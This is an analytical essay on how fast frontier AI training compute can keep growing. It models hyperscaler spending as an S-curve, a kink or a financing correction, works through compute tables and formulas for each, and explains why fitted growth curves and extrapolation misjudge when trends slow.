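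Even this is optimistic. OpenAI may already have trained something much larger than Grok 4 without disclosing it, which would leave less room for growth. Its chips are spread over many sites, and a single training run across all of them would be difficult. Researchers also need experiments to decide what to train at full scale, so a lab that gave up most of them would risk wasting its largest run. Nor can a lab reassign every chip that runs its models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that when a cloud company runs a lab's model for its own customers, the lab may have no control over that hardware.

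Serving users is getting more efficient, which could free some compute for training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6x, so the same service needs a smaller share of the chips. But revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown even faster, so rising demand has probably used up the gain.

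Leading developers can also take compute from the rest of the world. Josh You estimated for Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic held 15 to 20 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. That estimate depends on how quickly companies install new chips. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were working, and if it takes two, about 12 million. Epoch AI's newer estimates for the two labs, published in September, add up to 2.9 million, which is 18 percent of 16 million and 24 percent of 12 million.

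In You's illustration, the labs' compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The labs' share of compute would pass 80 percent within five years and reach 100 percent after 5.6 years, which would require other companies to give up all their compute. Epoch AI notes that long-term contracts tie up much of that compute. The labs can buy out other users, but this gets expensive. Anthropic did so when it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the older Colossus site and part of Colossus 2.

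The leading developers can each expand less if they all try to enlarge their share of the working stock at once. Adding Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceX's AI division brings the total to 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38 to 51 percent of that stock. Together, the five could enlarge their share only 2.0 to 2.6 times.

When hyperscaler capex stops growing, labs can still increase their compute by taking a larger share of the world's supply, but only if their own budgets keep rising. A lab can't outbid other buyers for that share if its investors withdraw.

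Labs that can still pay can keep growing by taking a larger share of the world's compute, which turns a gradual slowdown into an abrupt one. Suppose hyperscaler capex goes flat while OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling their compute each year. The world's stock would then grow about 1.8x in the first year and 1.6x in the second, instead of tripling. The two labs' share would rise from 20 percent to 44 percent in the first year and reach 100 percent before the end of the second. Their growth would then have to fall from 4x a year to around 1.5x almost at once, even though the stock's growth had been slowing gradually since capex went flat. Shifting compute inside a lab has the same effect. The largest training run keeps growing at the old rate while its share of the lab's compute rises. When that share reaches its limit, the run's growth drops to the growth rate of the lab's total compute.

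### Longer training runs

Epoch AI estimates from 38 models that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3x to 1.5x.

Developers can't keep lengthening training runs for long, because a developer that starts a run today commits itself to today's chips and training methods. A rival that starts later gets better ones, and if the first run is long enough, the rival can finish on the same day with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

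A short calculation gives the same result. For a run that has to finish on a given date, each extra month of length adds computation but moves the start back to a time of worse technology. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year and price-performance by p, the value of a run that lasts d years is proportional to d × (a × p)^(−d). This is greatest at:

d = 1 / (ln a + ln p)

With Epoch AI's central figures of 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x a year for price-performance, the best length for a training run, d, is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. It would be about 12 months if algorithms improved only 2x a year, and less than six months if they improved 6x a year.

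On the current trend, training runs will reach the length limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If they reach it in May 2027, they can become only about 15 percent longer than in December 2026. Longer runs would therefore add little compute if spending stops in 2028, as in Nesov's scenario. If the limit arrives in September 2029, runs could still become about 2.5 times as long.

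A spending slowdown could itself raise the limit on how long training runs should last. Developers that get less new compute each year can run fewer large experiments, which may slow algorithmic progress and so make longer runs worthwhile. Rising budgets also give developers a reason to start runs late, since waiting lets them afford more chips, so flat budgets might favor longer runs. Including budget growth of 2.4x a year in the formula shortens the best run from 8.6 months to about five. Epoch AI leaves budgets out because developers can add newly bought chips to a run that has already started, so this second effect is probably small.

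Longer runs also leave less compute for a lab's other work. Chips that train one model for nine months can't be used for experiments or customers during that time, so for a lab with a fixed number of chips, extending a run has the same drawback as giving it a larger share of them.

If spending stops growing before training runs reach their maximum length, the 1.4x annual growth from longer runs would multiply the residual 1.4x, and training compute would grow about 2x a year until runs reached that limit, then 1.4x a year. If runs reach the limit first, compute growth would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x while budgets are still rising. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs, but at these more recent rates the share is closer to a fifth. Developers could make up the difference by building larger systems sooner or by spreading a run over several sites.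 Building larger systems sooner would cost more, so developers could reach their spending ceiling earlier once runs stop getting longer.

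## Three spending paths worked through with the same numbers

This example compares the S-curve, the kink and the financing correction using the same illustrative numbers, which are not a forecast. Annual spending starts at 1 and can grow at most 2.4x a year, price-performance improves 1.4x a year, and the ceiling is 10.

The 2.4x growth rate is Cottier and colleagues' estimate for the amortized cost of training runs. They got 2.5x from cloud rental prices and from the purchase price of the hardware. The ceiling is a round number within the range that Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* suggests. Its projected systems for 2028 and 2030 would cost about 5.6 and 31 times as much as the 2026 one.

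**Path A** is an S-curve. The logistic equation has an exact solution, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give in a general form. With g as the full yearly growth factor of spending, it becomes:

S(t) = K / (1 + (K/S₀ − 1) × g^(−t)) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 2.4^(−t))

**Path B** is a kink. Spending grows 2.4x a year until it reaches 10 during year 3, and then stays there.

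**Path C** represents a financing correction. Spending matches path B up to year 3, halves over the next two years, then grows 1.2x a year.

The fall in path C resembles what happened in US telecommunications after 2000, when capital spending roughly halved within three years. In December 2001, the research firm RHK estimated that North American carriers had cut capital spending 28 percent that year and would cut it another 20 percent in 2002, according to Compound Semiconductor's *RHK Sees Rebound In North American Service Provider Capital Expenditures In 2003* (2001). Spending in path C falls 29 percent in each of its two bad years. RHK also expected a recovery to $80 billion by 2005, or growth of about 1.15x a year from the 2002 low, slightly slower than the 1.2x in the example.

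### Compute bought each year

Multiplying each year's spending by that year's price-performance gives the compute it buys, measured in units of what the year 0 budget bought.

| Year | Spending, A | Spending, B | Spending, C | Compute bought, A | Compute bought, B | Compute bought, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
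| 2 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 27.4 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 30.2 | 38.4 | 27.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 48.3 | 53.8 | 26.9 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 71.9 | 75.3 | 45.2 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 103.4 | 105.4 | 75.9 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 146.4 | 147.6 | 127.5 |

Dividing each year's compute by the previous year's gives the growth factors:

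| Year | A: S-curve | B: kink | C: correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95x | 3.36x | 3.36x |
| 2 | 2.60x | 3.36x | 3.36x |
| 3 | 2.17x | 2.43x | 2.43x |
| 4 | 1.82x | 1.40x | 0.99x |
| 5 | 1.60x | 1.40x | 0.99x |
| 6 | 1.49x | 1.40x | 1.68x |
| 7 | 1.44x | 1.40x | 1.68x |
| 8 | 1.42x | 1.40x | 1.68x |

Path A starts below 3.36x because spending is already at a tenth of its ceiling in year 0. Its growth then slows every year and first drops below 1.5x in year 6. On Path B, spending stops growing abruptly when it reaches the ceiling partway through year 3. The yearly figure still takes two steps to fall from 3.36x to 1.4x, because year 3 includes time both before and after spending levels off.

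In year 3, path B buys 65 percent more compute than path A. By year 8, the difference is less than 1 percent, because both budgets are then at or near 10 and chips cost the same on both paths. From year 0 to year 8, path B spends 17 percent more in total than path A but buys only 8 percent more compute, because most of the extra spending comes early, when compute is still expensive.

On path C, cheaper chips almost offset the fall in spending. Spending halves over two years, so it is multiplied by 0.707 each year, while the compute each dollar buys is multiplied by 1.4. Developers therefore buy 0.707 × 1.4 = 0.99 times as much compute each year as the year before. In year 5, they spend half as much as in year 3 but buy only 2 percent less compute. They still fall far behind developers on path B, whose compute purchases double over the same two years.

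Once spending on path C starts to recover, compute grows 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68x a year, faster than on either of the other paths. Growth alone is a poor guide to a developer's position, because in year 6 a developer on path C has the highest growth but buys 40 percent less compute than one on path B. By year 8, the gap is 14 percent. If spending kept growing 1.2x a year, it would return to 10 shortly before year 9.

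Whether path C catches up with path B depends on how fast spending is assumed to rebound. US telecommunications spending grew only about 3 percent a year between its low in 2003 and 2022. At that pace, spending on path C would still buy 45 percent less compute in year 8 than spending on path B, although AI is more likely to recover quickly because chips have shorter lives.

### The stock of working chips

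The next table gives the compute stock on each path, assuming that every chip works for five years. It also assumes that purchases grow 3.36x a year before year 0 on all three paths, but this doesn't affect the figures from year 5 onward.

| Year | Stock, A | Stock, B | Stock, C | Growth, A | Growth, B | Growth, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.5 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 2.38x | 2.71x | 2.71x |
| 4 | 58.4 | 81.5 | 70.3 | 2.05x | 1.88x | 1.62x |
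| 5 | 105.8 | 134.3 | 96.1 | 1.81x | 1.65x | 1.37x |
| 6 | 174.7 | 206.2 | 138.0 | 1.65x | 1.54x | 1.43x |
| 7 | 270.5 | 300.3 | 202.6 | 1.55x | 1.46x | 1.47x |
| 8 | 400.2 | 420.5 | 302.6 | 1.48x | 1.40x | 1.49x |

Spending growth stops abruptly on path B, but growth in the chip stock slows gradually. In year 4, developers on path B buy 38.4 units and retire 0.3, starting from a stock of 43.4, so the stock grows 1.88x. Purchases are large compared with the stock because it still includes chips from years with smaller budgets. Growth slows as those chips retire. The stock in year 7 contains the purchases of years 3 to 7, and the stock in year 8 contains those of years 4 to 8. All these purchases came from a budget of 10, so each is 1.4 times the one before, and the stock grows by the same factor. Growth therefore first falls to exactly 1.4x in year 8, the year of the kink plus the chip life.

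On path C, the stock grows most slowly in year 5, but it still grows 1.37x even though spending has halved. Developers buy 26.9 units that year, slightly fewer than the year before, and retire only the one unit bought in year 0, so they add a net 25.9 units to a stock of 70.3. The stock would shrink in year 5 only if developers bought less than one unit, which would require spending to fall about 98 percent from its peak.

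Real retirements have been similarly small. Epoch AI estimates that Volta chips provided 96 percent of the computing power of all working Nvidia AI chips at the start of 2020 and 2 percent at the end of 2024, mainly because newer chips had added so much capacity. Retiring every Volta chip then would have cut the total by only about 2 percent.

The correction affects the stock for longer than it affects purchases. In year 8, purchases on path C are 14 percent below those on path B, but the stock is 28 percent below because it still includes the small purchases made during and just after the slump. Purchases on path C are about five months behind those on path B, while the stock is a year behind.

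The world's compute stock also lags changes in purchases. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. If purchases had always grown at a steady rate, the stock and new installations would have grown by the same factor. Purchases grew faster in 2023, at about 6x a year, so part of the stock's growth in 2025 probably came from that earlier surge, as it does on path B after the kink.

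Hyperscalers depreciate their chips over five or six years, which is another guide to how long chips last. One critic, Brightman, thinks the real lives are much shorter (Fortune, 2026). The investor Michael Burry considers two to three years realistic, according to the National Law Review, while Nvidia responds that customers choose four to six years based on how long chips have actually stayed in use. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers, while Meta lengthened its own.

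| Chip life | Year in which B's stock growth reaches 1.4x | Lowest growth of C's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 | 0.99x |
| 3 years | 6 | 1.22x |
| 4 years | 7 | 1.34x |
| 5 years | 8 | 1.37x |
| 6 years | 9 | 1.38x |

If chips last only two years, the chip stock shrinks slightly during the correction. If they last four years or more, their exact lifespan hardly changes the low point on path C, but it still changes how long the slowdown takes on path B.

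The chip lifetimes that critics cite may be too short for estimating the compute stock. Brightman counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. But an owner who has already paid for a chip can gain by running it as long as the revenue covers the running costs, provided that no better chip needs the space and power. A chip that was a bad investment can therefore remain in the compute stock.

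### Deriving the dates

On path B, spending reaches the ceiling when S₀ × g^t = K. Taking logarithms gives the date of the kink:

t = ln(K/S₀) / ln g = ln 10 / ln 2.4 = 2.303 / 0.875 = 2.6 years

Raising the ceiling by a factor of m adds ln m / ln g years, as on the S-curve, so a ceiling 2.4 times as high delays the kink by exactly one year. Price-performance does not appear in the formula because it affects how much compute the money buys, but not when spending stops growing.

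In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) similarly calculated when the cost of the largest training run would exceed US GDP if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5x a year. A model on that trend would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021. At constant prices, the formula above shows the cost reaching roughly $26 trillion about four and a half years later, which agrees with their date of June 2026.

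Price-performance affected Lohn and Musser's calculation because they fixed the growth of compute instead of spending. If computing power gets cheaper, developers can follow the same compute trend with slower growth in spending. But this delayed the date only to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest. They were right that it couldn't last, as training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, less than half the rate they extrapolated.

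An S-curve has no single date at which growth stops, so its date depends on a chosen threshold. For compute growth of 1.5x a year, the calculation starts from the growth rate at any moment, written in logarithms:

ln(compute growth) = ln g × (1 − S/K) + ln p

Here, p is the yearly growth factor of price-performance. Let u be the unused share of the ceiling, 1 − S/K. Growth equals 1.5x when:

u = (ln 1.5 − ln p) / ln g = (0.405 − 0.336) / 0.875 = 0.079

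Spending has then reached 92 percent of its ceiling. Putting this share into the solution for S(t) gives the date:

t = [ln(K/S₀ − 1) + ln((1 − u)/u)] / ln g = (2.197 + 2.459) / 0.875 = 5.3 years

The first term is the 2.5 years spending takes to reach half its ceiling, and the second is the 2.8 years it takes to go from there to 92 percent. This is consistent with the table of yearly growth, where path A drops below 1.5x in year 6, because the year 6 figure averages growth between years 5 and 6.

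### Other ceilings and starting rates

With the other numbers unchanged, large differences in the ceiling move both dates by only a few years.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of starting spending | Kink on path B, years | Compute growth on path A falls below 1.5x, years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 24 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 8.1 |

Raising the ceiling twentyfold, from 5 to 100, delays the kink by less than three and a half years. In every row, path A reaches 1.5x two and a half to three years after path B's kink, so assuming an S-curve instead of a kink shifts the date about as much as changing the ceiling tenfold.

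The starting growth rate of spending is uncertain too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts annual growth in the hardware cost of the leading systems at 1.9x, while Epoch AI's latest figure for the cost of training runs is 3.5x.

| Full growth of spending a year | Kink on path B, years | Compute growth on path A falls below 1.5x, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 2.4x | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 2.9x | 2.2 | 4.6 |
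| 3.5x | 1.8 | 4.0 |

If spending grows faster, the slowdown comes sooner and is sharper. At 3.5x a year, spending reaches ten times its starting level in 22 months, and annual growth in compute purchases then falls from 4.9x to 1.4x.

The ceiling could also keep rising. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a compute path from OpenAI's own spending forecasts. It grows at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly, and they assume that the growth rate for 2029 to 2030 continues afterwards. If spending on path B grew 1.2x a year after year 3 instead of levelling off, developers would buy about 2.5 times as much compute in year 8. That would change the path far more than replacing the kink with an S-curve of the same height.

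### Other residual growth rates

The low residual growth rate in the next table matches the 30 percent a year that Rahman reported, and the high rate is close to Epoch AI's estimate for chips bought since 2023.

| Residual growth rate | B after the kink | C while spending falls | C in the recovery | Lowest growth of C's stock | A falls below 1.5x, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.30x | 0.92x | 1.56x | 1.31x | 4.4 |
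| 1.4x | 1.40x | 0.99x | 1.68x | 1.37x | 5.3 |
| 1.5x | 1.50x | 1.06x | 1.80x | 1.42x | Never |

If spending halves over two years while price-performance improves 1.5x a year, developers still buy more compute each year. Their compute purchases would stay flat if price-performance improved by the square root of 2, or about 1.41x, a year, because chips would then become twice as cost-effective over the same two years. The evidence on price-performance doesn't settle whether the actual rate is above or below 1.41x.

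The "never" in the last column comes from the choice of threshold. Growth on path A approaches the residual rate from above, so it can't fall below 1.5x if the residual rate is 1.5x. Measuring the slowdown by spending instead avoids this. After 4.9 years on path A, spending growth falls below 1.1x a year, regardless of chip prices.

By year 8, the residual rate affects compute purchases more than the shape of the path does. On any of the three paths, developers buy about three times as much compute that year at a residual rate of 1.5x as at 1.3x. At a given residual rate, the choice of path changes that year's purchases by at most 14 percent. The shape has its largest effect earlier. In year 5, developers buy twice as much compute on path B as on path C, about the same difference that the two residual rates produce by then.

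A steady residual rate is also a simplification. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 23 percent more performance in 2024 than in 2023, and 91 percent more in 2025 than in 2024. If years 4 and 5 of the example had these gains, compute purchases on path B would grow 1.23x and then 1.91x, instead of 1.4x in both years. On path C, where spending falls by the same percentage in both years, purchases would fall 13 percent in year 4 and rise 35 percent in year 5.

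## Why extrapolation misses the shape

In the worked example, spending is identical on the kinked and correction paths until year 3, so an analyst with only the spending figures up to then could not tell whether a plateau or a slump was coming. Growth on the S-curve slows from the start, but the early slowing is usually too small to measure.

### What early data can fix

Sandberg and colleagues explain the problem by writing the S-curve in a more general form:

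y′ = k × H(y) × y

Here y is the level of whatever is growing, k is its full growth rate, and H is a damping function that starts at 1 and falls to 0 as y approaches the ceiling, L. In the logistic equation, H(y) = 1 − y/L. Early observations were made when H was still close to 1, so they give a good estimate of k. But they contain almost no information about the ceiling, where H reaches 0, or about the turning point, when the yearly increases stop getting bigger. The turning point depends on how H behaves around the middle of the curve.

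Perfect data would still be enough if the path were certain to be logistic. The equation has three unknowns, and three exact observations determine them. For three equally spaced values of spending, S₀, S₁ and S₂, the ceiling K works out to:

K = (1/S₀ + 1/S₂ − 2/S₁) / (1/(S₀S₂) − 1/S₁²)

The formula returns the correct ceiling of 10 for path A in the worked example. The table shows what it returns if the last of the three figures is slightly wrong. The middle column extends the path back two years and uses years -2 to 0, when spending rises to 10 percent of the ceiling. The right-hand column uses years 0 to 2, when spending rises from 10 to 39 percent of the ceiling.

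| Error in the last figure | Estimated ceiling, years −2 to 0 | Estimated ceiling, years 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 5% too low | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| No error | 10 | 10 |
| 5% too high | No ceiling | 16 |
| 10% too high | No ceiling | 39 |

In the earlier period, true growth slows only from 2.34x to 2.26x a year. If the last figure is 3.5 percent too high, the slowing disappears and the data look exponential.

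Estimates of yearly growth in training costs are imprecise, with an interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. An S-curve that starts at 2.4x growth per year does not slow to 2.0x until spending reaches 21 percent of the ceiling, so measurement error could hide a developer's slowdown until then.

Hyperscaler capex figures come from company accounts and are far more precise, but they don't reveal a ceiling either. In Vanguard's series, annual growth rose from 1.56x in 2024 to 1.73x in 2025 and 1.87x in 2026, so an S-curve fitted to these years has no finite ceiling.

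Even perfect data fail if the S-curve might not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues show this with a simple damping function:

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

H equals 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, so growth is exponential, with no damping. Above that point, H falls linearly to 0. Paths with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until y reaches 0.5, half the lowest ceiling, so nobody could tell them apart using data from that period, even with infinitely many exact observations.

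Suppose spending starts at 1 and grows 2.4x a year under this function. A budget with a ceiling of 10 and one with a ceiling of 100 match for 1.8 years, until both reach 5. Growth in the budget with the lower ceiling then slows to 1.55x a year at 75 percent of its ceiling and 1.19x at 90 percent. This slowdown is much gentler than a kink, but growth up to half the ceiling gives no more warning of it. The turning point also comes at exactly half the ceiling, when the slowdown begins, so an analyst cannot see it approaching.

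Knowing that growth has passed its turning point isn't enough to predict its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues draw four curves that follow the same logistic path up to a level of 0.5 and then slow at different speeds. The slopes they give imply ceilings from 0.67 to 1.

Growth curves that look the same early on can diverge when later growth depends on different people from early growth. In one simulation by Sandberg and colleagues, an epidemic spreads through two groups, one with 10 percent of the population and the other with the rest. Two outbreaks with very different immunity and incubation periods produce the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverge strongly. Sandberg and colleagues make the same point about new technologies, whose first users may behave differently from the majority.

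AI spending has a similar structure. Until 2025, the hyperscalers' operating cash flow exceeded their capex, but further growth now depends on lenders and shareholders. The earlier growth rate reflects how willing the companies were to spend their own money, so it is very weak evidence of how much others will lend them.

### Why fitted curves bend too soon

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated a contagion among individual agents and fitted logistic curves to the case numbers at a series of dates. Until the true turning point arrived, each fit put the turning point close to the date of the forecast.

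In a logistic curve, the turning point comes at half the ceiling, so placing it today means guessing that the ceiling is twice the current level. Early estimates of the ceiling tend toward that value, according to Sandberg and colleagues. It is a fair guess for someone who knows nothing about the scale of the process, but it can soon turn out to be wrong, because hyperscaler capex doubles in 16 months when it grows 1.7x a year.

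They measured the resulting bias with a logistic curve whose true ceiling is 1. They estimated the ceiling from five noisy observations taken before the turning point, the last at 27 percent of the true ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates averaged 0.88. With the true growth rate supplied, they averaged 1.04.

A shortfall of 12 percent is small, but the test was easy. Sandberg and colleagues started by assuming that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The true ceiling was 1, the middle of that range, so guessing the midpoint without any data would have given the exact answer. Real forecasters can't count on starting with a range centered on the true ceiling, so their errors can be much larger.

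The sensitivity table above suggests another reason for the bias. Errors in one direction lower the estimated ceiling, while errors in the other can remove it altogether. A forecaster who discards fits without a ceiling as failures is left mainly with low estimates of the ceiling.

Forecasters have been predicting a peak in world oil production too early for decades. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that output would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since repeatedly predicted an imminent peak, but production has kept rising. A paper published in July 2020 used a logistic model to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times as many.

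### Training costs and capex

Forecasts of AI spending have mostly erred in the same direction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. Participants estimated how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' median as $35 million, with a 90 percent interval for the median of $10 million to $70 million. Cotra's model had assumed $1 billion for 2025.

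The actual costs fell between the two. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $40 million to train, so costs passed the superforecasters' figure more than a year before the date it was meant for. The forecasting site Metaculus resolved the earliest year of its question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* at $178 million, about five times the superforecasters' median. By July 2026, the most expensive training run on Dror Poleg's dashboard had cost around $400 million.

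By published figures, Cotra's $1 billion forecast was therefore at least two and a half times too high. But she expected the most expensive run to be unreleased, and public estimates would miss such a run. When she updated her forecast in 2022, she had also become more doubtful that any run would cost $1 billion by 2025.

The superforecasters were further off on growth. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, or grows less than 1.1x a year. Hadshar reports that many participants estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiple. Some teams argued that the trend could not last many more years, or that large companies were cutting costs. Both arguments were sensible, but neither was a reason to expect growth to stop within two years. A later review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that Cotra came close on spending growth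 and made her largest error on algorithmic progress.

Wall Street analysts repeated the superforecasters' mistake even though they had much better data. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their consensus implied that hyperscaler capex would grow roughly 20 percent that year. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that it grew more than 50 percent in each year. In December 2025, the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion, about 27 percent more than Vanguard's total for 2025. Analysts also expected quarterly growth to slow from 75 percent to 25 percent by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the four largest spenders' capex was up 84 percent.

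A week into 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a consensus estimate averaging $500 billion a year for 2025 to 2027. Vanguard's more recent figures for those years average $764 billion.

By June, analysts had raised their figures for 2026 and moved the expected slowdown to 2027. 龙玥 (2026) reports in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽* that they expected growth of 84 percent in 2026 and 22 percent in 2027. Since 2024, their forecasts for the following year have stayed between 20 and 30 percent, although actual growth has never been that low. The expected slowdown moves later as the forecast date does, like the turning point in the simulated contagion.

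TrendForce has revised its figures often enough to show this month by month. Its *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) covers eight large cloud companies, and TrendForce has since added ByteDance.

| Date of forecast | Capex growth in 2026 | Capex growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 24% | – |
| November 2025 | 40% | – |
| Early 2026 | 61% | – |
| May 2026 | 79% | – |
| Early August 2026 | 90% | Nearly 50% |
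| Late August 2026 | 98% | 50% |
| October 2026 | 106% | 60% |

TrendForce first raised its forecast within four weeks, in *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025), after the companies published their quarterly results. New company guidance also led to the increase in May, described in *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). Forecasts that follow company guidance this closely can't be much more accurate than the guidance, and companies seldom announce budgets more than a year ahead.

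Part of the error, though, concerns prices rather than the amount of hardware. 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元* (2026) gives three reasons for the higher 2027 forecast, none of which adds computing power: complete servers are getting more expensive, shortages are raising component prices, and some suppliers want customers to pay in advance.

TrendForce's forecast for 2026 AI server shipments has changed little by comparison. *AI Server Shipments Forecast Raised to Nearly 31% YoY in 2026* (TrendForce, 2026) raised expected growth from 28 percent to nearly 31 percent in August, and the October forecast was 32 percent. For 2027, the firm expects shipments to grow almost 36 percent and their value more than 90 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). That implies the average AI server would cost about 41 percent more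 than in 2026. Newer servers are also more powerful, so shipments understate the growth in computing power.

Memory accounts for much of the higher cost. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will make up 47 percent of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. If total capex grows 50 percent in 2027, as TrendForce expected at the time, spending on everything else falls about 9 percent. UBS's split of AI capex suggests a similar shift. The analysts who predicted a sharp slowdown in 2027 could therefore be roughly right about processors even if they are wrong about total spending.

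Forecasters have predicted slowdowns too early in other trends. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the solar power forecasts in the International Energy Agency's yearly World Energy Outlook. In each edition, the agency predicted that new installations would level off or decline, but they kept growing. The United Nations has likewise repeatedly predicted that the decline in some countries' birth rates would slow, long before it did.

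### When the straight line fails

Extending the current growth rate avoids these errors but misses the eventual slowdown. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Hadshar notes that later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Extending the original trend for four years would have overestimated training compute by a factor of 40.

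Extending OpenAI's trend further would have produced a larger error. Lohn and Musser examined a very similar trend, on which a single training run would have cost more than US GDP by mid-2026. The most expensive run with a public estimate cost about $400 million. Some of OpenAI's error came from having few models to measure, so the example doesn't show a clean change from one growth rate to another.

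The airspeed record leveled off more clearly. It climbed for decades as engineers replaced propellers with jets and improved each generation of engines, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers an hour. Nobody has since found it worthwhile to pay for something faster. A line fitted to the record until then would have predicted further increases.

Extending the current trend still does well in forecasting contests. By the time 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, individual participants had failed to beat a simple rule that did this. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* attributes this partly to the fact that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities whose trends persisted. Participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

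Extrapolation's past accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict when a trend will end. If a trend lasts ten years and then stops, a forecaster who extends it one year at a time is right ten times and wrong once. The one miss barely changes the forecaster's average score, but it is the only forecast that matters to someone who wants to know when the spending trend will end.

If spending grows 2.4x a year and then levels off, a forecast that misdates the plateau by two years ends up 5.8 times too high if its date is late, or 5.8 times too low if its date is early.

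### Causes, scenarios and Lindy's law

The most informative remedy is to work out what will stop the growth. If forecasters know the ceiling from independent evidence, they need past data only to estimate the growth rate, and past data are good for that. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are in the population, and an engineer could have calculated roughly how fast a jet plane can fly.

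This approach assumes that the forecaster has identified the right limit and that the limit stays in place. Hubbert's successors knew that the Earth's oil is finite and that extraction would eventually become too expensive, and they had decades of data. Their forecasts still failed because they didn't know where the limit was.

In June 2026, when the consensus forecast for hyperscaler capex in 2027 was $920 billion, Goldman Sachs analyst Ryan Hammond tried to estimate the upper limit on such spending. He first assumed that AI would add as much investment, relative to GDP, as railroads and cars once did, which gave $1.1 trillion. For the most optimistic case, he estimated the cash the companies would generate and the debt the investment-grade bond market could absorb, and arrived at $1.4 trillion.

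TrendForce's October forecast comes to about $1.35 trillion for the five American companies if their share stays near 90 percent, and UBS's November figure for the hyperscalers is $1.75 trillion. The forecasts cover different companies, and rising memory prices inflate the later figures. Even so, a mainstream forecast exceeded Hammond's extreme case after only five months. His method was more accurate than the consensus, but his ceiling was probably too low.

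A forecaster who must rely on a fitted curve can at least correct for its bias. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the turning point as a lower bound. They also pass on the forecaster Theodore Modis's suggestion to fit several curves with different weights on the data and keep the one with the highest ceiling.

Both corrections assume that most of the slowdown comes late, as it does on a kinked path. If growth instead slows strongly at first and only mildly afterwards, the fitted ceiling is too high and should be read as an upper bound. Longer construction times could cause this kind of early slowdown in AI spending, because they slow today's large projects even though spending may still be far below what companies can afford.

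**Scenarios** let the forecaster consider several curves instead of choosing one, but the list must include something close to what will happen, and the probabilities usually come from judgment. In the worked example, developers buy between 27 and 54 units of compute in year 5, depending on the path. If the ceiling were so high that spending kept growing 2.4x a year, they would buy 428. Omitting that case is therefore a much bigger mistake than confusing an S-curve with a kink.

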